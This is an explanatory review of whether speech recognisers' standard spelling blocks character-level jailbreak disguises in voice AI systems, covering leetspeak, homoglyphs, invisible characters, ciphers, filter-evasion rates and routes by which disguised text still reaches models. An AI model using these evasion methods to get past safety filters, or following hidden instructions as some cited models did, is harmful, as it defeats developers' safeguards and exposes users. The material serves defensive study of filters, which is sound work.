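# Standard spelling in speech transcripts as a barrier to character-level jailbreak tricks

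## How disguised spelling gets past text filters, and what changes when the request is spoken

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the refused answer anyway. Many developers add a text filter as a further safeguard. This is a separate program that reads the request before the model does, or the answer before the user does, and blocks what it classes as harmful. Some jailbreaks get past the filter by changing the characters of a request, so that "garden" becomes "g4rd3n". This trick is harder to use when speaking to a voice assistant, because the speech recogniser, the software that turns speech into text, usually writes words in their standard spelling, which may remove the disguise before the filter reads the request.

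The word "jailbreak" has a narrow and a broad sense. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, use it only for attacks on a model's own safety training. They distinguish these from prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, apply it to any malicious text meant to pull a model away from its developer's intent. By their definition, a user who gets Hindi out of a tool meant for Spanish translation has jailbroken it. A filter for harmful content would have nothing to catch in that exchange, so the narrow sense is more useful for this subject.

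### Why a disguise works on text

Character-level obfuscation changes the letters or symbols of a request while leaving its meaning recoverable. It succeeds when the model can recover the meaning and the filter cannot. The simplest filters match a list of forbidden words, so changing a single letter defeats them. Other filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are themselves language models. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) attributes their failures to training data, since a filter may have learned from different text than the model it protects and so may never have learned to read the disguise. The paper cites earlier research in which such disguises got past prominent guard systems in up to 100% of cases.

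Disguised spelling gets past text filters partly because it changes how words are split into tokens, the chunks of text that a language model receives. A common word usually has a token to itself, but a disguised word is broken into fragments. Zychlinski and Kainan ran a 613-character passage of English through the tokeniser of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and got 128 tokens; the same passage in a simple cipher produced 294. The token that a filter has learned to associate with harm is no longer there, though a filter can also count the fragments and treat a large number as a warning sign.

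Disguised spelling can also weaken the model's own refusals. The further a request lies from the examples in a model's safety training, the less reliably that training applies, even where the model's general training lets it read the request perfectly well. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) calls this "mismatched generalisation", a term from earlier work by Wei and colleagues.

The word "garden" in the main disguises looks like this:

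| Disguise | "garden" becomes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | gardin, or grdn | Some letters are wrong or missing, but a reader can still guess the word |
| Leetspeak | g4rd3n | Digits or symbols replace the letters they resemble |
| Homoglyph | gаrden | The second character is a Cyrillic "а", which looks like the Latin "a" and has a different code |
| Invisible character | garden | A character of zero width sits between the "r" and the "d" and does not show on a screen |
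| Cipher or encoding | jdughq, nedrag, Z2FyZGVu | A fixed rule transforms the whole word: each letter moves three places along the alphabet, the order reverses, or the Base64 scheme recodes it |

A program that compares character codes won't match any of these strings to "garden", including the two that look exactly like it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) classifies misspellings, encodings and homoglyphs as ways to evade filters, and zero-width characters as a way to hide text from people. These categories overlap somewhat, since a zero-width character in the middle of a word also breaks a keyword match.

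Some filters do catch some disguises. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard model for AI agents. The model's risk categories include Base64 text, words with their letters spaced apart and words with stray characters inside them. Each category comes with harmless counterparts, such as a question about the delivery of order A7B3D, because a filter that blocks every odd string would also block many customers' ordinary questions. How often a disguise works therefore depends as much on the filter as on the disguise, and figures from older filters do not carry over to newer ones.

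### Where a voice system has a transcript

Damianakis and Psounis classify a spoken instruction by its text and treat the sound as a means of delivery, like an email or a web page. That seems right for most attacks. A role-play scenario, for example, stays the same when someone reads it aloud. Spelling tricks are an exception because delivery by voice can rewrite the text, depending on how the voice system works.

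In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser produces a transcript, a language model receives only that transcript and writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, but replies were slow and information was lost between the models, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The design remains common, which *You Are the Trigger* (2026) attributes to its modularity and its fit with existing text models. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends it to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages or run policy checks before the language model answers. The filter and the language model in such a system read the same transcript and receive no other form of the request.

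An end-to-end speech model takes in audio directly. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni as examples. Such a model needs no transcript to answer, but the product around it often makes one anyway, for captions, records or moderation. OpenAI's Realtime service sends the user's audio to a separate recogniser. OpenAI tells developers to treat the resulting transcript as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard", and says it may arrive before or after the model's reply. With Google's Gemini Live, developers have to switch on transcription of the user's speech, according to the documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. GPT-Live-1, a later OpenAI model that can listen and speak at once, supplies transcripts itself, but its working context includes audio tokens that do not appear in the transcript,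 according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*.

Some end-to-end products have transcribed the user's speech only so that a filter could check it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that handles text and audio in a single neural network. As one safeguard, OpenAI ran an existing moderation classifier over text transcriptions of spoken prompts and replies. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, but doesn't specify whether the checks work on text or sound.

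The two designs also overlap more than their names suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, as if it were transcribing internally and then answering the text, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. GPT-Live mixes the designs in another way, conducting the conversation itself but passing harder work to a separate text model. In one configuration, the developer's application has to build that request from the transcripts, so the text model can receive the transcript's spelling of a word that GPT-Live received as sound. OpenAI warns that these transcripts may contain mistakes.

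### Four conditions for a spoken trick

In a cascaded system with a filter on the transcript, a spelling trick has to meet four conditions:

1. **It can be spoken.** The disguise must make some difference to the sound. A homoglyph makes none, since "gаrden" and "garden" are the same word aloud.
2. **The transcript keeps it.** The recogniser must write down the disguised form, or something equally unfamiliar to the filter, and not the dictionary word.
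3. **The filter misses it.** The filter must read the disguised form and let it through.
4. **The model still understands it.** The language model must recover "garden" from whatever the transcript contains.

Write S, K, F and M for these four events, in that order. The probability that a disguised request gets all the way through is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(S, K, F and M) = P(S) × P(K | S) × P(F | S, K) × P(M | S, K, F)

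The bar means "given that". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speaker voices the disguise successfully in 90% of attempts, the transcript keeps it in 20% of those, the filter misses 60% of the disguised transcripts, and the model understands 80% of those the filter misses. The trick then works in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0864 of attempts, or about 9 in 100. Someone who types the disguise skips the speaking and transcribing steps and succeeds in 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of attempts, assuming the other two rates stay the same. With these numbers, nearly all of the added protection comes from the recogniser.

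The conditions in the formula matter because the four events are not independent. A mild misspelling may survive transcription more easily than a cipher does, but it also looks more like the plain word, so the filter is more likely to catch it. A strange string may get past the filter for the same reason the model cannot read it. Multiplying four rates measured in separate experiments on different tricks therefore gives a number that does not describe any actual attack.

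The product leaves out a second way past the filter. When the recogniser restores the standard spelling, the filter receives a plain request, and filters miss some of those too. In the invented example this happens in 72 of every 100 attempts (0.9 × 0.8). If the filter misses 5% of plain requests, another 3 or 4 attempts get past it.

A speech recogniser may well remove deliberately disguised spelling, but its own errors can also hide harmful content from a text filter. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of safety checks on spoken dialogues, tested a text-based judge on the true wording and then on transcripts from Whisper, a widely used recogniser. The share of harmful cases that the judge caught fell from 45.7% to about 28%, while its treatment of harmless cases barely changed. The paper's explanation is that only a few words in a dialogue carry the evidence of harm, so a small transcription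 error can erase it.

An end-to-end speech model works from the audio, while the filter checks a transcript, if there is one. Standard spelling in that transcript still helps the filter. But if the recogniser garbles the request into something harmless, the filter passes it, and the model may still process the original request correctly from the audio. In a cascade, the model receives the same transcript as the filter, so the error would spoil the request for the model too.

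Transcript checks can also finish too late. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes checks that run on fragments of the transcript while the conversation continues. An application can use them to block an action or redirect the model, but it can't take back audio the caller has already heard. To keep the caller from hearing unchecked speech, the developer has to hold the audio until the check finishes, which adds delay.

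Even when all four conditions are met, a model can decode the request and refuse it. In the text-only tests in *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), models were asked to analyse computer code whose comments contained sensitive phrases in leetspeak. The disguise affected how the models recognised the phrases, but it did not lead them to design any action around those phrases. The product above is best read as an upper limit on what the disguise itself can achieve.

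### Who is speaking

How well transcription blocks these tricks depends on what the attacker can send. Someone speaking live, such as on a phone call, can send only speech. GPT-Live-1 supports live conversation, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) mentions restaurant reservations and customer support as uses. A live speaker can mispronounce a word, spell it out, or adjust after hearing the reply, but cannot replace a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" by voice.

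An attacker who plays synthetic speech also sends nothing but sound, and most of the research is about this kind of attacker. Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches the model only through audio made with text-to-speech. Synthetic speech is easy to vary and repeat. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open-source models on 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. When they simply had each request read aloud, 7.1% of the requests succeeded on average. When they tried many versions of each request, varying the accent, emotion, speaking rate and other features, and counted a success if any version worked, the average rose to 45.8%. None of this involved spelling, but a low success rate per attempt protects much less against an attacker who can make many attempts.

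Text-to-speech also adds a step that live speech does not have, because the software must convert "g4rd3n" into sounds. It may say "garden", read out the digits, or produce something else. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4o card that it expected text-to-speech to lose information from text that relies heavily on symbols or white space, and in its own spoken tests it either avoided such text or rewrote it first. If an experiment feeds leetspeak to text-to-speech and finds plain words in the transcript, the result may therefore reflect the voice software rather than the recogniser.

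Transcription into standard spelling remains a barrier on a voice-only phone line, but an attacker can bypass it in an app that also accepts typed text. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* shows developers how to add typed messages to the same session as the audio, and for GPT-Live, OpenAI advises sending typed values such as order numbers straight to the text model so that it can use the exact characters. This is sensible for order numbers, but it also means that a typed "g4rd3n" or a homoglyph, which speech can't convey, arrives intact. Such disguises are then as hard to filter as in any text chat.

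## How a speech recogniser chooses a spelling

A speaker pronounces "g4rd3n" the same way as "garden", so the recogniser has to choose the spelling in the transcript. Recognisers learn to spell from recordings paired with written transcripts, and people who write transcripts mostly use dictionary spellings.

### From sound to text

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, follows the usual steps, first turning the audio into acoustic features (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). It cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands in each. A second of speech becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers.

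An encoder then compares each column with its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that each comparison covers about 40 milliseconds, long enough to include the brief closure of the mouth in a "d". Later layers relate each moment to the rest of the clip. The encoder's output describes the sound in context but contains no letters.

A decoder produces the text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder's output and the tokens already written. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a decoder whose tokens are single letters, digits and punctuation marks. After "g", such a decoder could write either "a" or "4". Whisper's tokens are often longer, so a common word like "garden" may need only one or two.

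The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. No computer could check every possible transcript, so many recognisers use beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial transcripts, extends each by a token and drops the least probable. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) kept five partial transcripts at a time in the tests for *The Hidden Cost of Digits*. A transcript that begins "g4" gets a low probability at its second character, so beam search usually drops it before the word ends.

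### Why one spelling wins

The search aims at the most probable text given the audio:

t* = argmax P(t | audio)

Here t stands for any possible transcript, and "argmax" means the t that makes the probability largest. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) give the same rule and treat beam search as an approximation to it.

Bayes' rule shows what happens when two spellings share a sound:

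P("garden" | audio) / P("g4rd3n" | audio) = [P(audio | "garden") / P(audio | "g4rd3n")] × [P("garden") / P("g4rd3n")]

The first fraction on the right compares how well the two spellings fit the sound. If people pronounce both the same way, it equals 1, and the choice depends only on how common each spelling is. Some recognisers compute the two parts with separate models and multiply the results. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) describes Google's recogniser of the time this way, and reports that the recogniser matched nonsense syllables to meaningful words. Whisper estimates the left side directly, but the result is similar, because a spelling that rarely accompanied a sound in training gets a low probability.

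Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 10,000 times this word occurs in the training transcripts, the writer put "garden" 9,989 times, "gardin" 10 times and "g4rd3n" once. Suppose also that a speaker can either say the ordinary word or stress the odd ending, "gar-DIN", which fits "gardin" 20 times better than it fits the other two. The recogniser's probabilities are then:

| Transcript | Speaker says "garden" | Speaker says "gar-DIN" | Speaker says "gar-DIN" to a recogniser with weaker spelling habits |
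|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 99.89% | 98.0% | 33.2% |
| gardin | 0.10% | 2.0% | 66.4% |
| g4rd3n | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

In the middle column, the speaker pronounces the misspelling clearly, but the recogniser still writes "garden". The sound fits "gardin" 20 times as well, but "garden" is 999 times as common. The last column shows the result if the recogniser treats "garden" as only 10 times as likely as "gardin" before it considers the sound. In that case it writes "gardin". It doesn't choose the leetspeak form in any column, because no ordinary pronunciation favours it.

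The rule also makes spelling more uniform than the probabilities suggest. Given the same audio and context, a recogniser that follows the rule strictly never writes a spelling with a 2% probability, rather than writing it in 2% of transcripts.

Context can change which spelling the recogniser chooses, because P(t) is the probability of the whole sentence. An odd spelling is more probable after "my username is" than after "water the". When two dictionary words sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", the neighbouring words usually determine the choice.

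### Scoring letters separately or in sequence

How strongly a recogniser favours standard spelling depends partly on its design. Many recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which scores each short stretch of audio, or frame, almost independently. According to *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), such a model gives every token a probability in every frame. The simplest way to get text is to take the most probable token in each frame, merge repeats and delete the blanks. If "–" stands for a blank, "gg–aarr–dde–n" becomes "garden".

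Many different strings of frames can collapse to the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(t | audio) = Σ over strings π that collapse to t of Π p(πᵢ | audio)

An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper multiplies probabilities that depend on what it has already written:

P(t | audio) = Π p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁, audio)

In the first formula, having already written "gard" doesn't change the odds of "i" against "e". In the second it does, because the decoder has learned which letters or tokens tend to follow "gard". *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a survey of systems that turn brain signals into text with the same two formulas, notes that the second gives more coherent text but relies more on learned expectations. A CTC model should therefore be more likely to spell a non-word as it sounds.

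The difference is smaller in practice than the formulas imply. In *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that CTC models learn an internal language model anyway, because a powerful encoder can carry information about neighbouring sounds into each frame. Developers can also add a separate language model during the search.

*Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way CTC can miss a mispronunciation. CTC tends to place its evidence for a sound late in that sound. If someone says "buy" with the opening vowel of "boy", the word still ends on the same glide, so CTC can miss the wrong beginning.

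A CTC model's alphabet also limits what it can spell. *FuseAlign* (2026), a paper on software that matches existing text to audio, notes that digits and symbols fall outside the alphabets of character-based CTC tools. A recogniser with such an alphabet could not write "g4rd3n", though it might well write "gardin".

### Dialect, misreadings and names

German dialects are a good test because they include spoken forms with no standard spelling. Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues ran both kinds of recogniser on recordings of professional speakers reading children's stories in dialects of south-east Germany. They report the results in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), where "ASR" means automatic speech recognition. A transcriber wrote each of the 3,257 dialect sentences twice, once by ear and once in Standard German.

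Whisper's transcripts were nearly always closer to the Standard German version than to the dialect version, which was written by ear. The CTC models, MMS and two sizes of XLS-R, were closer to the dialect version by character error rate (wrong, missing and added characters, divided by the number of characters in the reference text). The larger XLS-R model had a rate of 26% against the dialect version and 33% against the standard one. By word error rate, the same measure for whole words, the CTC models were about equally far from both. The models differ in size and training data as well as in their decoders, so the decoder may not explain the whole gap. But XLS-R kept more of the dialect than Whisper did even after extra training on Standard German recordings, which should have pulled it towards standard spelling.

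In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the best Whisper model wrote the exact Standard German word in 75% of cases where the dialect form differed in pronunciation or word endings. For example, it wrote "euch" ("you") for the dialect form "eich". A spoken "gardin" resembles these cases because it is also close to a standard word. Where the dialect used a different word altogether, 63% of the output was wrong. Whisper also turned "ausschwärma", a dialect form of "spread out", into "Ausschwärmer" ("swarmers"), which is the wrong word but is spelled correctly.

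In *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition*, Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2024) compared recordings of 71 Dutch pupils with the story they were reading. Transcripts from Wav2Vec2, an encoder that developers commonly pair with CTC, differed from the story 1.85 times as often as the children did. Whisper's transcripts differed only 0.58 times as often, so it appears to have corrected some of the children's reading errors.

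Among its failures on misread words, Whisper wrote the correct word in 24 cases and left the word out in about 200, while Wav2Vec2 wrote the correct word in 51. Some of Whisper's omissions were probably first attempts that the child then repeated correctly. The difference between correction and omission matters for disguised requests because a corrected "garden" reaches the text filter in plain form, while an omitted one reaches neither the filter nor, in a cascaded system, the language model.

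Names are a milder test of unfamiliar words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recognisers, including current products, in October and November 2026 on English messages read by one speaker. All eleven wrote names correctly less often than other words. Deepgram's Nova-3 had the largest gap, at 81.4% against 91.1%, and the only one that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of these systems can evidently write an unusual word when it is a name that might have appeared in their training data, but an invented misspelling would not have appeared there.

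### A habit that training and prompts can change

Whisper spells words such as "garden" in the standard way because its training transcripts generally did. Its vocabulary does not require this. Its tokens are built from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can express any Unicode string, even a word with a Cyrillic "а" in it. OpenAI also did little to standardise the web transcripts in Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data.

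The same training also led early versions of Whisper to guess speakers' names, because many web transcripts include them. The guesses were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues removed this behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

Training can also weaken a recogniser's tendency to use standard spelling. In *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (2025), Dietz Smith, Yee and colleagues at Apple sought exact transcripts of children's reading. An unmodified medium-sized Whisper model had a word error rate of 9.7%, higher than the 6.5% achieved by simply copying out the text the children were supposed to read. After training on exact transcripts, with the intended text supplied as a prompt, the model's error rate fell to 4.0%.

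A prompt alone can also change what Whisper writes. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) gave it unrelated text full of deliberate errors, and the transcripts then captured more of the children's mistakes. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that a prompt can supply obscure or technical words but often makes Whisper write words that nobody said. If an app's prompt lists a brand called "Gardin", Whisper would presumably be more likely to use that spelling for every caller.

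In some newer recognisers, the language model plays a much larger part. *Voxtral* (2025) describes two models from the French company Mistral that attach Whisper's encoder to a full language model. In the larger one, the language model accounts for 22.9 billion of the 24.3 billion parameters. Mistral used another recogniser to transcribe training audio that had no transcript, so its models can pick up that recogniser's spellings. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to filter machine-made transcripts out of Whisper's training data.

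A larger language model probably makes a speech recogniser favour familiar words more strongly, but it does not guarantee a faithful transcript. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) explains that language models store words with related meanings close together, whereas speech encoders group words by sound. When the researchers made a model predict the sounds first, its mistakes on rare and unknown words were closer to what the speaker had said. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists odder failures, in which LLM-based recognisers translated speech, omitted it, or carried out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

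A recogniser's tendencies can affect even which script it uses. Mansoor and colleagues played 20 Urdu clips to Qwen, an open model, which wrote 17 of them mostly in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, although the testers had selected Urdu. Zoom's recogniser, which has no Urdu setting, wrote 19 of the 20 in Latin letters. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are similar, so the sound does little to determine the script. A filter that had learned Urdu only in its usual script might have trouble with either result, even though the speaker had disguised nothing.

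### How formatting can rebuild leetspeak

Inverse text normalisation turns spoken forms into written ones. *Towards Efficient Simultaneous Inverse Text Normalization with Pretrained Text-to-Text Language Model* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "one point two dollars", which becomes "$1.20". Its system marks the words in the recogniser's raw text that need a different written form, rewrites them with a trained model and copies the rest unchanged. Other systems rewrite the marked words with handwritten rules, which are slow to write. A model that rewrites the whole sentence can produce fluent text with the wrong meaning.

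Whisper has no separate formatting step, because its training transcripts already contained digits and symbols. *Dual-Form ASR* (2026) presents a Chinese recogniser that can write either the spoken or the written form, depending on its prompt.

Recognisers differ widely in how they write numbers. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Qwen spelled out 68% of the numbers that were digits in the script, and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe spelled out 45%. Two AssemblyAI models instead turned about 41% of number words into digits. Kacprzak and Fraś found that Whisper mostly writes digits while Canary 1B, an Nvidia model, writes only words, and they trace the difference to training. They got Whisper to write more number words by giving it a prompt in which every number was spelled out.

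These habits matter when a speaker dictates characters one at a time. Suppose someone says "g, four, r, d, three, n". Depending on the formatting, the transcript could contain any of these:

- **Spoken form kept:** g four r d three n
- **Numbers converted:** g 4 r d 3 n
- **Numbers converted and characters joined:** g4rd3n

The last line is leetspeak again, even though the speaker said only ordinary letter and number names. Formatting software needs to join characters like this to make spoken identifiers usable. *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of workplace speech, includes the identifier "ID7824956", read aloud as "ID seven eight two four nine five six". Judged by its form alone, "g4rd3n" could also be a product code. The same kind of rule joins initials, so that "u, s" becomes "US". Recognisers vary considerably in what they write when people spell words aloud.

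Software can also join numbers that should stay separate. Kacprzak and Fraś tested the text-cleaning code that OpenAI published for scoring Whisper's transcripts. The code removes commas before it converts numbers, so it turned "One hundred, two, one, one" into "10211". A speaker's pauses may not keep dictated characters separate if the software discards the punctuation that marks them.

### Spoken programming questions

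Computer code contains many strings that are not dictionary words and whose exact characters matter. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these strings in spoken questions about Python, Java and PHP. A language model rewrote the code in a form that text-to-speech software could pronounce, and the software then read the questions aloud in English and four Indian languages. The rewriting turned "print_sum" into "print underscore sum" and "getUserInfo" into "get user info", so the capital letters in "getUserInfo" were gone before any recogniser received the audio.

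The recognisers then lost more information. Whisper, which transcribed the English questions, wrote "real lock open close parentheses" for the command "realloc()". It turned "#include" into "cache include", presumably because "hash" sounds like "cache". "getUserInfo" came out as "get use run foe", and "ASCII" as "ask key". Each piece is a dictionary word, or close to one, but the whole no longer matches anything in the code. A different recogniser transcribed the Indian languages, often with word error rates above 50%.

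The transcripts preserved meaning better than spelling. When the researchers searched a collection of code using the original English questions, the right answer was among the first five results 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the raw transcripts. A language model can evidently work out much of what a speaker meant even when the exact spelling is lost. This also makes it easier for a disguised prompt to remain usable after transcription garbles it.

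Havare and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, repair the transcripts before the search, which raised the figure to 90%. They instructed it to restore misheard code terms, so that "underscore" became "_" and "ask key" became "ASCII". On English programming questions, the full system with this repair step had a word error rate of 19.9%. Two end-to-end speech models that transcribed the audio themselves, Phi-4 and Qwen3-Omni-Flash, had rates of 27.9% and 39.6%, but neither had a repair step.

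This kind of repair works against standard spelling because it is meant to restore unusual strings. A repair model that turns "order underscore i d" into "order_id" might also turn "g four r d three n" into "g4rd3n", or decode it as "garden". If the filter runs before the repair, it never checks the text that the language model receives.

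## Leetspeak, misspellings and unusual Unicode

Many written disguises don't change how a word sounds, so they disappear when someone reads the request aloud, before the recogniser processes it. Others do change the sound, and only these are left for the recogniser to correct. The transcript then depends on how it interprets the sound. The table shows the expected result for several disguises of "garden". Its entries are predictions based on how people read and how recognisers choose spellings, not measurements.

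| Written form | A person probably says | Text-to-speech may say | Likely transcript of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| gаrden (Cyrillic "а") | garden | garden, or a word with a sound missing | garden |
| garden, with an invisible character inside | garden | garden, or two fragments | garden |
| GaRdEn | garden | garden, perhaps oddly stressed | garden |
| gardan | garden | garden | garden |
| gadren | garden, or "GAD-ren" | "GAD-ren" | garden, or a wrong guess |
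| harden | harden | harden | harden |
| g4rd3n | garden | "g four r d three n", or a garbled word | garden |

### Disguises that make no sound

Homoglyphs, invisible characters and odd capitals never reach the recogniser when a person reads a word aloud. Protection against these tricks doesn't depend on standard spelling. Even if a recogniser spelled every word phonetically, nothing in the audio would lead it to write a Cyrillic "а".

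Removing spaces would also have no effect in speech. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, altered 20,705 Twitter posts from a hate-speech collection and submitted them to two older classifiers. Removing every space was the most effective single change against Google's Perspective classifier, moving 79.8% of the posts out of its "toxic" category. Homoglyphs moved 57.2%, invisible characters 46.9% and typing errors 31.2%. When a person reads "thegardenisopen" aloud, however, it is an ordinary sentence, and the recogniser inserts the spaces.

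Kahu and Ahuja call their homoglyph substitution "leet speak", although it replaces letters with lookalikes from Cyrillic, Greek, Armenian and other scripts rather than with digits. This matters for speech because software can read out a digit's name but normally has no such name to read for a Cyrillic "а".

Invisible characters can also carry a hidden message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models would follow instructions encoded entirely in such characters. When the models had tools they could use to decode the text, Claude Sonnet complied in 47.4% of tests and GPT-4o-mini in 0.9%. A caller reading the visible text aloud over the phone would not convey the hidden message, because they cannot see it.

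### Misspellings made for the eye

A misspelling that keeps the sound, such as "gardan", becomes "garden" in the transcript because the recogniser favours the common spelling. The misspellings that researchers use against text filters often rearrange letters instead, in ways that a silent reader barely notices.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, swapped two letters inside a word but kept the first and last in place, because changes in the middle harm readability less. Kahu and Ahuja used a fixed rule. They swapped the middle two letters in words with an even number of letters, so "garden" became "gadren". In longer words with an odd number, they swapped the letters on either side of the middle one, so "flour" became "fuolr".

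A person reading "gadren" aloud may simply say "garden", which removes the misspelling. If they sound out the letters instead, they say something like "GAD-ren". That matches no dictionary word, so the recogniser might write "garden", an unfamiliar name, or a pair of short words. Other misspellings, such as "fuolr", have no obvious pronunciation.

A wrong guess in the transcript may also make the intended word harder for the language model to recover. The model can rearrange the letters of a typed "gadren" into "garden", but a transcript of the spoken "GAD-ren" may contain different letters.

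Some misspellings are themselves dictionary words. "Harden" is one letter away from "garden", and if it is spoken clearly, a recogniser will probably transcribe it as "harden". Standard spelling doesn't help the filter here, because "harden" is already a standard spelling. The language model in a cascaded system must then infer the intended word from the sentence. "Water the harden" might provide enough context, though that context could also lead the recogniser to output "garden".

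### Leetspeak depends on the reader

People still use leetspeak to get past filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of an online gaming platform, describes a user who wrote "n@me" after the filter blocked an earlier message. The study also distinguishes characters that look like a letter, such as the "5" in "CHAT5", from those that stand for a sound, such as the "8" in "d8ing".

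A person who knows the convention says "chats" and "dating". Software that names every digit gets close to "dating", because the writer wanted the sound "eight". But it turns "g4rd3n" into "g four r d three n", and it may read "n@me" as "n at me". Experiments with human and synthetic voices could therefore give opposite results for the same string. A human speaker removes the disguise by saying the ordinary word, whereas the synthetic voice says the digits as words, and the recogniser's formatting then determines whether the transcript contains "g4rd3n" again.

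Text-to-speech can also destroy the word along with the disguise. Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-TTS*, disguised sentences from audiobooks, had software read them aloud, and used a recogniser to check how much of the original wording survived. They compared a conventional model, which looks up each character by its code, with one that receives a small picture of each character. On clean text the two had word error rates of 2.5% and 2.3%. The table gives their rates as the chance of replacing each eligible character rose from 10% to 100%:

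| Disguise | Conventional model | Picture-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 26.7% to 119.6% | 5.0% to 34.9% |
| Leetspeak | 15.4% to 101.2% | 9.9% to 77.2% |

Error rates above 100% are possible because the recogniser can add words as well as get them wrong. At that level, the transcript is useless to both a filter and a language model. The recogniser's preference for standard spelling could not restore these sentences because the audio no longer contained the words.

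The results for homoglyphs show that a "silent" character can still affect synthetic speech. A conventional model treats a character it has never seen as the blank symbol used to pad text, so it may drop the vowel from "gаrden", where a person would read the Cyrillic letter as an ordinary "a". The leetspeak figures probably overstate the problem for commercial voices, because the training text for these two models contained no digits. A commercial voice would be more likely to read "4" and "3" as "four" and "three".

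*EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that symbols are hard for text-to-speech. It tested voices on material including web addresses, phone numbers, equations, abbreviations and tongue-twisters. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listened to each voice and to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts and chose the better reading, so a score of 50% meant that the two were equally good. In the category for difficult pronunciation, only GPT-4o-mini-tts itself, given extra instructions, scored above 50%, and all seven open-source models did very poorly. These scores are relative, so they don't show what share of symbols a voice misreads, and the category was not designed to test leetspeak. Newer voices may do better.

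Developers often avoid the problem by cleaning the text before converting it to speech. To test *Voxtral*, Mistral turned three written benchmarks into speech. A language model identified questions that no one could naturally speak, such as tables and long passages of code, and Mistral discarded them. The language model rewrote other questions where needed, spelling out digits, expanding acronyms and removing formatting marks, and left the rest unchanged. OpenAI took similar steps for its spoken tests of GPT-4o.

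Such cleaning is sensible for a test of general knowledge, but it would spoil a test of leetspeak by changing the disguise before it reaches the recogniser. To separate the effects of the cleaning, the voice software and the recogniser, a researcher would have to keep and compare the exact text given to the voice software, the audio and the raw transcript.

### What jailbreak studies have tested

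No published study appears to have converted leetspeak or Unicode jailbreaks to speech, transcribed them with a speech recogniser and run the transcripts through a text filter. Arigala and colleagues' tests come closest, but they used harmless sentences and no filter. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, on text that had been converted to speech and transcribed by Whisper. It tested them on homoglyphs separately.

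Studies of spoken jailbreaks tend to leave out these disguises. The first draft of *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ciphers and Unicode among known ways to rewrite a prompt, but it uses attacks based on templates, such as invented scenarios, so that the requests still make sense as audio. The absence of leetspeak from a spoken benchmark is therefore not evidence that leetspeak fails in speech.

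Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested both typed and spoken requests, but had to use different tricks for each. Their method sends a model many random variations of a request and stops when one gets a harmful answer. For typed requests they made three kinds of change:

- **Scrambling:** they shuffled the middle letters of words longer than three letters, with a probability of 60%.
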